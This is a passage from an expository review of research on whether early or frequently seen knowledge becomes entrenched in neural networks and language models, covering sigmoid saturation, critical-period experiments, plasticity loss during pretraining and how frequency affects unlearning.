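This curve, the sigmoid, rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. Backpropagation multiplies a unit's error by the slope of the curve, which is $a(1-a)$ for a unit with output $a$. As Zevin and Seidenberg explain, a new network has small random weights, so its units start near 0.5, where the slope is steepest and learning is fast. Training on the early patterns drives the units toward 0 or 1, where the slope is close to zero and even a large error hardly changes the weights. Units in this state are called saturated.

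Suppose that a unit has learned to output 0.99 and the new training data require 0. The older networks typically minimised squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-t)^2$, where $t$ is the target. The push on $z$ is then the error times the slope:

$$(a-t)\,a(1-a) = 0.99 \times 0.99 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0098$$

A unit that outputs 0.5 gets a push of 0.125, almost thirteen times as much, although it is only half as wrong.

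In 1988, Fahlman proposed adding a small constant to the slope so that it never reaches zero. With a constant of 0.1, the push becomes $0.99 \times (0.0099 + 0.1) \approx 0.11$. Cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, cancels the slope completely. For a single unit, the loss is $-t\log a-(1-t)\log(1-a)$. Its derivative with respect to $a$ has $a(1-a)$, which equals the slope, in the denominator, so the push is $a-t$, or 0.99.

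| Loss | Push on $z$ | Push when the output is 0.99 and the target is 0 | Relative time for the output to fall to 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | $(a-t)\,a(1-a)$ | 0.0098 | 21 |
| Squared error with offset of 0.1 | $(a-t)\,(a(1-a)+0.1)$ | 0.11 | 5 |
| Cross-entropy | $a-t$ | 0.99 | 1 |

The last column covers the unit's whole descent, assuming many small steps at the same learning rate. The ratio is smaller than the hundredfold difference in the initial push because, under squared error, the unit changes faster once it leaves the flat part of the curve.

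Mermillod and colleagues tested this explanation with Fahlman's offset. In their simulations for *Computational Evidence That Frequency Trajectory Theory Does Not Oppose But Emerges* (2012), the advantage of early items disappeared with an offset of 0.1 and returned with an offset of zero. Since the network was otherwise identical, the flat parts of the sigmoid seem to have caused the effect there. However, Ellis and Lambon Ralph had made their network more plastic in the same way and still found an early advantage. Mermillod and colleagues suspect that the size or number of the training sets explains the disagreement. Saturation therefore causes some entrenchment, but it is probably not the only cause.

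Their simulations also provide the strongest support for the second premise. After a period of entrenchment, the network lost much less of its early learning when it later learned new sets of patterns one after another. In this kind of network, early learning can reduce how much later learning erases it, much as the comparison with a first language requires.

Little of this applies to a language model's output. As in the earlier "Paris" example, the cross-entropy gradient is largest when the model is confident in a wrong answer, so saturation doesn't keep training from changing that answer.

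It is less clear whether saturation matters inside the network. Cross-entropy cancels the slope only at the output, so errors still shrink as they travel back through saturated hidden units. Modern language models mostly avoid sigmoid hidden units. The OLMo models, for example, use an activation function called SwiGLU, which doesn't level off at an upper limit. But their attention mechanism weights earlier tokens by shares that add to 1, and the slope for a share $w$ is $w(1-w)$, the same expression as for a sigmoid. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, found that attention in OLMo 1B becomes more concentrated as pretraining goes on. Some saturation could therefore survive in attention, but this is a guess from the mathematics that their experiments don't test.

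### When old learning helps with new

Zevin and Seidenberg doubted that the age-of-acquisition effect applies to reading, because learning to read one English word helps a child read others, unlike learning a random string of digits. They trained a network to pronounce 2,891 one-syllable words. Some of the test words were common early in training and rare late, and others were the reverse. Words in the two groups appeared about equally often overall (198 and 196 times on average). The network was slightly better at the early words at first, but by the end of training its average error was 0.50 for both groups.

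The result held even for words with odd spellings, such as "beige" and "phlegm". The network learned the early ones after about 2 of the 10 rounds of training and the late ones after almost 7, yet it ended with 85% correct on both groups. During the last rounds, when the early words had become rare, their error began to rise again. A few more presentations stopped this. So the network was also beginning to forget the early words from lack of practice.

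Zevin and Seidenberg got a lasting effect only when the early and late words had no letter or sound in the same position. They trained a smaller network on 68 words, with words like "cog" and "hop" in one group and words like "bad" and "pane" in the other. The network eventually got every word right, but the remaining error was 0.74 for the early words and 1.13 for the late ones. When they repeated the experiment with groups that shared letters and sounds, the error was 1.13 for both.

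| | Presentations needed per early word | Presentations needed per late word | Final error, early and late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups share nothing | 242 | 270 | 0.74 and 1.13 |
| Groups share letters and sounds | 262 | 52 | 1.13 and 1.13 |

The late words needed only a fifth as much practice as the early ones when the two sets shared letters and sounds. This positive transfer was strong enough to cancel any entrenchment. The sets are tiny, but the comparison is convincing because the two versions of the experiment differ only in how the researchers grouped the words.

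The human evidence may have the same weakness. Earlier experiments matched early-learned and late-learned words for frequency using a count based on only about a million words of text. In counts of more than 16 million words, the early-learned words were usually more frequent. When Zevin and Seidenberg controlled for frequency across all school grades and for features such as word length and how easy a word is to picture, the age at which people learned a word explained at most 0.34% of the variation in response times, less than the amount of exposure explained.

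This suggests that if training order has a lasting effect on language models, it is more likely to affect isolated facts than grammar. Grammar is full of regularities that a model can reuse when learning from later text. Many facts are more like the words in the segregated lists, because knowing the capital of France doesn't help a model learn the capital of Peru.

### Maps that lose their plasticity on schedule

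A self-organising map learns without an error signal. Li and Zhao (2013), in *Self-organizing map models of language acquisition*, describe it as a grid of units, each with its own list of weights. When a word comes in as a list of numbers $x$, the unit with the most similar weights wins. The winner and its neighbours then move closer to the word:

$$m_k \leftarrow m_k + \beta\,(x - m_k)$$

Here $m_k$ is the list of weights of unit $k$, and $\beta$ is the learning rate. Training on many words places similar ones near each other, such as "horse" and "zebra". The neighbourhood is large at first, so a single word can reorganise a whole region. It then shrinks until each word changes little beyond its own unit.

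If L2 is introduced only after the map has settled, its words can't get a region of their own. The L1 words stay where they are, and the L2 words fill the gaps between the L1 words they resemble, so the L1 layout determines which L2 words are neighbours. This is a spatial version of the parasitism that Hernandez and colleagues describe, in which *tortuga* depends on "turtle".

In most such maps, the modeller sets in advance how fast the neighbourhood and the learning rate shrink. Li and Zhao criticise this because it ties learning to elapsed time rather than to what the map has learned, and because the map often loses its ability to learn new words. A fixed schedule in effect models a maturing brain, so it can't show that experience alone causes entrenchment. In their own model, DevLex-II, the neighbourhood depends on the map's current errors. But some of the stability still comes from the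 design, because they added a rule that a unit can't respond to more than one word in the same round of training. This leaves old words untouched while new ones are assigned to free units.

Language models have a similar timetable, since the learning rate usually falls toward the end of pretraining. But developers can raise the rate again when post-training starts.

### Language models that learn a second language

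Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested the premise more directly in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*. They trained two kinds of model from scratch on pairs of languages. GPT-2, with 137 million weights, predicts the next token, while RoBERTa, with 125 million, fills in missing tokens. Each language had 600 million tokens of film subtitles, books and Wikipedia, and the models normally went through each language's text six times.

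If there is a critical period, a late L2 should be worse than an early one, and L1 should survive even if the learner stops hearing it. To test the first prediction, the researchers used German or Finnish as L1 and English as L2. To test the second, they made English the L1 and German or Finnish the L2, so that they could measure English in both cases. They measured how well the model predicts English text, how often it prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one (BLiMP), and how well it does on comprehension tasks after some extra training on them (GLUE).

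| Training schedule | English as L2 | English as L1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English only | best | keeps improving |
| Both languages from the start | slightly worse than one after the other | same level as L2 |
| One language after the other | slightly better than both from the start | almost completely lost |
| L1, then both languages | worse than one after the other in GPT-2, better in RoBERTa | kept |
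| L1, then L2 with a penalty on change | much worse | partly kept |

Neither prediction held under ordinary training. Models trained on English late learned it at least as well as models trained on it from the beginning, and models quickly forgot English once it was removed from their training. Even after 48 rounds of training per language, models still forgot a substantial amount of their first language. These results are for German and Finnish, so they are not directly comparable with those for English, but there was no sign that eight times as much training had entrenched the first language.

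Another experiment compared eleven first languages, including Dutch, Korean and the programming language Java, using 100 million tokens of each. Models predicted English text slightly better after training on a related language, but their grammar scores varied almost at random. Java helped with English grammar more than most natural languages did. If first-language grammar had been entrenched and had interfered, a distant language should have noticeably lowered English grammar scores.

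To get the human pattern, the researchers had to build it in. They used elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss once L1 training is over. In its usual form, the new loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{L2}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of L1 training and $F_i$ estimates how much L1 depends on that weight. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a high $\lambda$, the models kept L1 but hardly learned L2. With a low one, they learned L2 and lost L1. Keeping L1 at full strength made the L2 loss about 1.5 units worse. The penalty also did more than slow the models down, since extra training didn't get L2 past a certain ceiling. Both signs of a critical period therefore appeared together, but only because someone had reduced the plasticity on purpose.

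This is strong evidence against the view that any successful learner becomes entrenched simply by learning. Constantinescu and colleagues claim only weak support for the conclusion that maturation must explain the human pattern. They suggest that the older networks may have become entrenched because they were so small, whereas their own had spare capacity. They also admit that their models were far from native speakers, scoring about 75% on the grammar test, where people agree with the expected answer 89% of the time.

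Their most important caveat is that raising the learning rate again at the start of the second language, as is normal in fine-tuning, may have restored plasticity the models had lost. If so, how well a first language survives in a network depends partly on a setting the developer chooses.

These tests also measure only what a model can do after the switch, so they could have missed a hidden remnant of English. The comprehension scores fell less than the grammar scores, which may be a sign of one. Constantinescu and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the extra training on the tasks, which let the models learn from English again. Savings would also produce a quick recovery, but they didn't check how well a model that had never seen English would do after the same training.

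### A speech model that forgot German

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Lost but not erased* by simulating international adoption with speech-to-text models. The models have 109 million weights, split between a 12-layer encoder that processes the sound and a 6-layer decoder that writes the words. The training data were about 1,000 hours each of English, French and German recordings from a public collection.

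In the main example, a model learned German for 8,400 updates, after which it got 13.8% of German words wrong, a decent result but far from the best it could have done. The researchers then switched the data and the tokenizer to French and kept all the weights. They compared this "adoptee" with a model that had learned only French and with one that had learned English, a relative of German, before switching to French. After a warm-up, the learning rate stayed constant, because a falling rate might have preserved traces of German.

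After 4,000 updates of French, the model's accuracy at predicting the next piece of German text had fallen to 25.9%. Its accuracy with scrambled audio was 25.4%, so the decoder was effectively not using the sound and was predicting from the preceding text alone. The earlier German training helped the model learn French. It reached 80% accuracy in French with 30% fewer updates than a model trained only on French, and by the end the two scored 93.6% and 93.7%, respectively.

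The researchers measured the fall to chance by connecting the changing encoder to the old German decoder. That decoder would fail if it could no longer read the encoder's states, even if those states still contained the sounds of German in a new arrangement. In terms of the four grades of change, the result showed that the readout had broken down, but not that the representation had gone.

Plantinga and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to recognise individual German speech sounds from each layer of the encoder. The adoptee model's advantage over the French-only model was largest in layers 1 to 4, which handle the raw features of sound. The advantage was smaller in layers 5 to 8, where speech sounds are easiest to recognise, and disappeared in layers 9 to 12.

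They also compared how different models organise the same 500 German recordings, by calculating which recordings produced similar internal states in each model and checking whether another model grouped them the same way. In layers 1 to 4, the adoptee's similarity to a German model settled about 8.3% above the level for a French-only model (95% interval 2.9% to 13.7%) and stayed there through thousands of hours of French. The higher layers showed almost no difference. However, the model that started with English scored 6.3% (2.4% to 10.2%), so this measure can't separate retained knowledge of German from a general familiarity with Germanic sounds.

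The trace left by German nearly doubled when the researchers extended the initial training from 3,400 to 5,000 updates, peaked at around 5,000 to 6,700, and had begun to decline by 8,400. In one of the four language pairs, English followed by French, the trace kept growing. These results don't support a simple rule that longer exposure means deeper entrenchment, though the range is narrow and 8,400 updates are not equivalent to a lifetime of exposure to German.

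The relearning test separates the effect of German from that of related languages more clearly. When the researchers trained the models on German again, the adoptee reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model (95% interval 12.3% to 16.2%; $S = 0.143$ in the savings formula from the human relearning studies). It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than the model that had started with English (10.9% to 14.8%). If the French-only model takes 100 steps, the adoptee takes about 86 and the English-first model about 98, so nearly all the savings come from German itself.

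To find out where the savings came from, Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of encoder layers between the adoptee and the French-only model. They trained the altered models on French for 2,000 steps, with most of the network frozen, so that the transplanted layers could adjust, and then retrained the models on German. Swapping layers 1 to 4 consistently left the smallest difference between the models, so those layers contribute most to the advantage. How much they contribute is less certain, because Plantinga and colleagues write in the abstract that the advantage disappeared but claim in the introduction only that a significant part of it did.

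This matches the human adoptees surprisingly well, including their faster relearning of speech sounds. Plantinga and colleagues' explanation is that later learning builds on earlier learning. Changing the low layers would disrupt everything above them, so they stay roughly the same while the higher layers can change. They conclude that lasting effects of early exposure aren't enough to prove that the brain has a biological window for language. They don't rule out such a window, since their models don't mature and they set the size and learning rate in advance. They also tested only low-level sound processing, and they expect weaker traces for grammar. Real emigrants usually keep some contact with their first language, but the models had none. The researchers also didn't systematically vary the network size, the amount of data or the choice of languages.

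"Entrenchment" may still be too strong a word for this result. Processing French also requires detectors for pitch and for the edges of sounds, so French training may have required little change in the low layers. The adoptee's faster learning of French fits this reading. If a trace survives because the new task can use it, that is positive transfer, and it would produce the same savings as entrenchment.

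Plantinga and colleagues and Constantinescu and colleagues both found that performance in the first language collapsed and that networks learned the second easily. They seem to reach opposite conclusions about critical periods because they accept different evidence as a sign of one. Poor resistance and measurable savings can go together, since a network can lose a skill completely in its behaviour and still have a head start in relearning it.

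### Later checkpoints learn less and forget more

These language experiments all used far less text than modern pretraining does. To study training at that scale, researchers need a large model's checkpoints, the intermediate versions saved during training, which developers rarely publish. Kim and colleagues used the checkpoints of OLMo 1B and 7B, two open models with 1 and 7 billion weights.

They measured how much of its stored knowledge a model draws on. Part of each layer works like a set of memory slots:

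$$\text{FFN}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V$$

Each row of $V$ is a slot, and $f(xK^{\top})$ gives how much each slot contributes for the input $x$. Kim and colleagues averaged these contributions over many tokens, turned them into shares $p_i$, and calculated the entropy $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$ for each layer. They call the sum over layers knowledge entropy. A layer with four slots that contribute equally has an entropy of 1.39. If one slot supplies 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17.

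Knowledge entropy fell steadily throughout pretraining in both models, so later checkpoints relied on fewer slots. The researchers then trained checkpoints from different stages on biomedical abstracts mixed with 130 paragraphs about invented people and things. Later checkpoints learned less of the invented material and lost more performance on six general tests. Knowledge entropy correlated with learning at 0.94 and with forgetting at −0.96. These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because any quantity that falls steadily during pretraining would show something similar.

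Kim and colleagues got better evidence from an intervention. They amplified the less active half of the final checkpoint's slots before training it on the new material, and the model then generally learned more and forgot less. Making those slots even less active had the opposite effect. But the amplified models still did worse than real mid-training checkpoints with similar knowledge entropy, so a narrow set of active slots is probably only part of the cause.

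Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related problem in which longer pretraining made OLMo-1B perform worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations meant to teach a model to be helpful and harmless. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it did up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a test of science questions. OLMo-7B showed no such reversal with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

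Published checkpoints come from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so a later checkpoint differs from an earlier one in its last learning rate as well as in the amount of text it was trained on. This problem also affects the results of Kim and colleagues. Springer and colleagues avoided it by training their own small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. The models with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary web text after the researchers added random noise of a fixed size to the weights or fine-tuned them at a fixed learning rate.

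A simplified mathematical version shows how this could happen. Springer and colleagues analyse a network that learns a set of features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma_n$ improves the model, but it also gives the noise something new to damage. If $d$ is the width of the network and $\gamma$ the size of the noise, learning the feature changes the loss after the noise by at least

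$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 can lower the loss by as much as 3, whereas a feature of strength 0.3, which the network learns later, raises it by at least 0.06. In this model, the network learns strong features earlier, and they survive better because of their strength, not because they were learned first.

The late checkpoints of Kim and colleagues had trouble both learning new knowledge and retaining old knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with a simple scale from too much plasticity to too much stability, on which a model that learns poorly should at least retain what it knows. Their explanation is that new knowledge has to go into the few slots already in use, where it overwrites what the model knew and is itself soon overwritten. A loss of plasticity can therefore make catastrophic forgetting worse.

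Whether old learning survives in a network depends on later training. Ellis and Lambon Ralph's early items did well because the network continued to train on them. Constantinescu and colleagues' models lost English when training on English text stopped, but kept it when that training continued. With a small enough learning rate, or a penalty on change, a network can retain old material without further training on it, but it then learns less new material. Springer and colleagues found the same trade-off. Gentler fine-tuning protected the model's existing knowledge but could leave it worse at the new task.

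So the second premise holds for some networks, chiefly small ones with sigmoid units and squared error, but does not generally hold for ordinary language models. If a heavily pretrained model learns to refuse only clumsily during safety training, resistance from the old concepts is not necessarily the cause. The model may have become bad at learning anything new, and the same training may have damaged other knowledge that nobody wanted to change.

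## Frequency: whether often-seen knowledge is harder to remove

Within one model, the learning rate and the loss of plasticity are the same for every fact. If entrenchment comes from use, a fact that appeared a million times in pretraining should still be harder to remove than one that appeared a hundred times. This part of the comparison with a first language is unusually easy to test in models, because researchers can count how often a fact occurs in a public training corpus, while nobody can make the same count for the sentences a child has heard.

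### What repetition does during pretraining

Studies from 2022 and 2023 found that language models recall frequent facts better than rare ones. The size of this gap varies among newer models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted entities by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a public database of facts. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.24 for the least popular group to 0.39 for the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed below 0.09 in every group. Larger models also need less repetition. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), the minimum popularity at which models answered 60% of questions about a fact correctly fell roughly as a power law of model size.

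Repetition also affects the form in which a model stores a fact. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation they looked for a single linear formula that turns the subject's internal state into the state from which the model predicts the answer:

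$$o \approx Ws + b$$

Here $s$ is the state at "France" in a middle layer and $o$ is the final state that yields "Paris". The same $W$ and $b$ have to work for every country. To test a formula, they used it to edit the subject's state and checked whether the answer changed as intended, for example from Miles Davis playing the trumpet to him playing the guitar. They call the success rate causality and treat a relation that scores above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear.

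Causality correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer appeared in the same training sequence. Causality passed 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (6 billion weights) and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this held no matter when in pretraining the pairs reached that count. A model can also answer correctly without such a formula. OLMo-7B matched stars to constellations with 84% accuracy when the prompt included examples, but causality was only 44%. These pairs had co-occurred 21 times on average.

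With a good linear formula for a fact, researchers can change the model's answer by editing one internal state. Frequency therefore makes knowledge easier to access from inside the model, which would not be expected if frequency entrenched it. However, Merullo and colleagues made these edits while the model was running and did not try to retrain it.

The effect of frequency on forgetting is less clear. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights five times for *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. They tracked its predictions on a million tokens of unseen text across 222 checkpoints, measuring surprisal, which is the pretraining loss with a base-2 logarithm. A token's age of acquisition is the point at which its smoothed surprisal curve has fallen halfway from chance to its lowest value, and its forgettability is the sum of all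 the rises along the curve.

| Property of the learning curve | Variation explained by the token's frequency | Added by its predictability from the previous four tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age of acquisition | 76% | 0.1 points |
| Final surprisal | 27% | 33 points |
| Variability late in training | 25% | 5 points |
| Forgettability | 8% | 15 points |

Frequent tokens were easier to learn, more stable and less prone to forgetting. Frequency explains most of the variation in when a model learns a token, but very little of the variation in forgetting. Forgetting depends more on how well the preceding words predict the token, much as a cue's reliability matters more than its availability in an adult's first language. The mix of training text also stayed the same throughout, so nothing pushed the models to forget what they had learned.

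Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, tracked whole facts. They labelled mentions of more than 7 million entities in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, and trained models with up to 1 billion weights on the text. They then tested the largest model every 20,000 steps. It learned frequent facts more often but also forgot them more often, losing 5.2% of those in the most frequent group. If this is a share of all facts in the group, rather than only those the model had learned, the higher loss may only mean that it had learned more of the frequent facts and so had more to lose. The model also learned the most during the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest, so facts seen late in training were not at an obvious disadvantage.

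Gottesman and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could override facts the model had learned. They gave the model a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, followed by the start of the same sentence, and checked whether it answered "Rome". After 10,000 training steps, this worked in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the group of facts. After about one pass through the data, facts whose subject and true answer had appeared together in at least 100 training steps had become hard to override. Facts with ten or fewer such steps remained easier to override, although less so by the end. Facts were also easier to override if the model had switched between right and wrong answers about them during training.

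This resembles entrenchment, and it depends on frequency in the expected direction. But a false sentence in a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the result only shows whether the model follows the prompt or its stored association. Developers also often want an assistant to ignore false statements about France.

### Ten times as many biographies

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested removal itself. Like most unlearning methods that work by further training, theirs minimises a sum of two losses:

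$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[L_{\text{forget}}\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[L_{\text{retain}}\right]$$

The first term is an average over the facts to remove and the second an average over facts to keep. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much weight the second gets. Without it, the model could lower the loss by answering every question with nonsense. The retain loss is the ordinary $-\log p$ of pretraining. For the forget loss, Krishnan and colleagues tried three options, where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$:

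- Gradient ascent uses $\log \pi(y\mid x)$, the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, so that training makes the answer less likely.
- SimNPO is a relative of direct preference optimization that has a rejected answer but no preferred one. With its optional margin at zero, the loss is $\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\pi(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)$, where $|y|$ is the length of the answer and $\beta$ a constant.
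- Refusal training uses $-\log \pi(\text{"I don't know"}\mid x)$, so the model learns a new reply.

Their controlled experiment used 10,000 invented people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They trained models with 20 million to 210 million weights from scratch on biographies of everyone and on questions and answers about half of the people. One sixth of the people had ten times as many biographies as the rest. By the end of training, the models scored around 80% on questions about people who had appeared only in biographies, whether those people had many biographies or few.

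The researchers then made the models unlearn one attribute, such as the employer, for either the frequent people or an equal number of rare ones. They trained only on questions and separately tested whether the models could complete biography sentences such as "She worked at". With gradient ascent on the smallest model, the question score fell below 20% for both groups, at a similar pace. But the model still scored about 20 points higher on completing the biographies of frequent people than those of rare people. The pattern was the same with SimNPO and with the larger models.

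The model lost the answers to both groups of questions about equally fast, so frequency did not protect the facts where the unlearning pressure was greatest. Frequency did affect how far the damage spread to biography text, which the unlearning never targeted. In terms of the grades of change, both groups lost the readout that training targeted, but the underlying knowledge survived better for the frequent people. The effect of frequency is therefore narrower than "frequent facts are harder to unlearn" suggests.

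The gap between questions and biographies widened with model size. Larger models became better at withholding the answer to a question but could still write it in a biography. The largest model tested was tiny by current standards, so it is unclear how far the trend continues.

Refusal training was the exception, because the model kept rare facts as completely as frequent ones. Biography completion never fell below 98% for either group. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models, which had never seen the words "I don't know", simply memorised them as a response. Of the three losses, refusal training is the most like safety post-training, which also teaches a new reply to an old request.

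The unlearning also damaged knowledge of people outside both the forget and retain sets. In the gradient-ascent example, scores on questions about them fell by 25%, while scores for completing their biographies fell by 10%.

### Capitals, books and general facts

Krishnan and colleagues then studied OLMo-7B, whose pretraining text is public. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as "China" and "Beijing", occurred within 200 tokens of each other, and divided the facts into three groups by frequency.

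| Facts | Median count, rare group | Median count, middle group | Median count, frequent group | Frequent : rare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 202,202 | 1,749,344 | about 360 : 1 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 7,436 | 21,362 | about 170 : 1 |
| General facts (ZSRE) | 226 | 1,940 | 185,913 | about 820 : 1 |

The model had to unlearn either the frequent or the rare group, with the middle group as the retain set. The researchers tested it with rephrased questions. They also asked it to judge whether the answer paired with a question was right, and measured the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False".

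For the same loss of general ability, scores fell less for frequent facts than for rare ones on both the rephrased questions and the true-or-false test. Even when scores for frequent facts fell on the rephrased questions, their true-or-false score stayed at 99% or higher. A model could stop answering "Beijing" and still confirm that Beijing is the capital of China.

The rare capitals weren't very rare, since their median count was almost five times the average count at which Merullo and colleagues found linear formulas in another version of OLMo-7B. The difference between frequent and rare capitals is therefore unlikely to be explained by whether the model had formed a linear representation.

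The counts are also rough. The rare group includes *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*, whose full title appeared near Shakespeare's name only 128 times. The fact that Shakespeare wrote *Othello* must appear far more often in the training data. Mistakes like this put well-known facts in the rare group and probably make the effect of frequency look smaller than it is.

### How hard each loss pushes

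Before unlearning, a model usually gives frequent facts a higher probability, which changes how strongly unlearning pushes against them. In gradient ascent, the push on the score of a one-token answer with probability $p$ is $1-p$, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to that score, so it is close to zero when the model is almost certain. In refusal training, as in the earlier "Paris" example, the push on the old answer's score is $p$.

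| Forget loss | Push when $p = 0.99$ | Push when $p = 0.60$ | Push when $p = 0.01$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| SimNPO with $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Refusal training | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Gradient ascent therefore starts out forty times weaker on the answer with 99% probability than on the one with 60%. Saturated units in older networks caused a similar problem, but here the flat region comes from the choice of forget loss. If a frequent fact outlasts a rare one under gradient ascent, it may only have received weaker updates, which doesn't show that it is harder to remove.

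This objection matters less for the invented biographies. Both groups' question scores started at about the same level and fell together, although equal scores do not guarantee equal probabilities. The objection matters more for OLMo, where Krishnan and colleagues divided each group's score by its starting value. This corrects for a higher starting score but not for a weaker push.

Krishnan and colleagues report that rare facts fell further than frequent ones in all their OLMo experiments, including those with refusal training. In refusal training, greater confidence in a fact means a stronger initial push against it, so a weak push can't explain why the frequent facts were harder to remove. However, the frequent facts also had further to fall.

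### What else comes with frequency

Frequent facts also differ from rare ones in that a model may be able to infer them from related facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that seemed to have unlearned that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model still retained the facts that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place, which together imply the missing fact. Many related facts, such as the location of the parliament, similarly indicate which city is a country's capital.

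The invented biographies leave little to infer, because the researchers drew most attributes at random. Only the employer's city depends on another attribute, the employer. Inference therefore can't explain most of the 20-point difference in the biographies, though it may contribute to the OLMo results.

Whether a fact's connections to other facts protect it also depends on the unlearning method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) compared how well models recalled facts with how strongly each fact was linked to others. Before unlearning, well-connected facts were easier to recall, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After a method that overrides the model's answers, the correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty on drifting from the original outputs, they were negative in all eight combinations of model and topic,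 at −0.14 to −0.25. The proposed explanation is that linked facts share weights, so gradient ascent on a whole topic changes those weights repeatedly.

Frequent facts also appear in more wordings. This was true even of the invented people, because each extra biography used newly sampled sentences. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) tested the effect of wording by fine-tuning models on invented facts, with either one or three descriptions of each. They then applied gradient ascent or another unlearning method and tested the models with new phrasings. Models that had learned from three wordings did as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons. More wordings seem to make a fact easier to remove, so they probably don't explain why the frequent biographies survived.

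The surrounding text was a bigger obstacle to removal. When Wu and colleagues trained models on paragraphs that each combined many facts about a person, unlearning some of those facts damaged the others at nearly the same rate. Most results were close to 0.5, the score at which wanted and unwanted facts disappear equally fast. Removing everything about some people and nothing about others worked better, raising one Llama-2 result from 0.53 to 0.66. A frequent fact usually shares its paragraphs with many facts that developers want to keep, so removing it may damage those facts even if it is not especially resistant itself.

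Wu and colleagues' models had learned the facts in fine-tuning, which may make them unusually easy to remove. *PULSE* (2025) found that, in a model that handles both images and text, unlearning fine-tuned knowledge reduced general ability by at most about 10%, while unlearning pretrained knowledge reduced it by more than 90%. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) suggests this is because fine-tuned facts are relatively isolated, and an unlearning method may only have to reverse the fine-tuning. The invented biographies are better evidence because the models learned them from scratch, though their training data contained nothing else.

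The last possibility is that training on the retain set teaches the model what the forget set is supposed to remove. The model can't learn where a particular invented person worked from questions about other invented people. But repeated training on the capital of Slovakia could help preserve the model's general way of recalling capitals from countries, and this might help it recall China's capital more than Aruba's. Krishnan and colleagues used the same retain facts for both groups, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't rule this out.

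### Popular facts that break more easily

A recent result seems to contradict all of this. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a network of 432,562 facts and fine-tuned four models, with 2 billion to 31 billion weights, on false replacements such as Lyon for Paris. They then tested each model on connected facts it had previously got right. All four models were more likely to get the popular ones wrong than the unpopular ones. Changing a popular fact also tended to cause more errors on connected facts, though this was clear in only one model.

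The disagreement is partly about what "popular" means. Zhang and colleagues count how many facts in their network share the same answer. By this measure, the country of an obscure French village is popular knowledge because "France" is the answer to many questions, even if the village hardly appears in the training text. They acknowledge that they did not measure how often the whole fact appears. A model may also get such questions right by guessing a common answer, and answers guessed this way are easy to change.

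Some of the damage also looks general. In one test, after 100 edits, Qwen3.5-9B failed 90% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, although none of them shared an entity with the edits. The scoring required an exact match with an accepted answer, so a change in how the model phrased its answers could have counted as forgetting.

The same experiments do show that a retain set can protect facts it never mentions. Zhang and colleagues penalised changes to the model's output on a few prompts about facts that had no path to the edited ones in their network. In Qwen3.5-9B, the share of connected facts that turned wrong fell from 80% to 68% when these prompts were about popular facts, to 72% when they were about rare ones and to 75% when they were chosen at random. This strengthens the suspicion about the retain set in the OLMo study.

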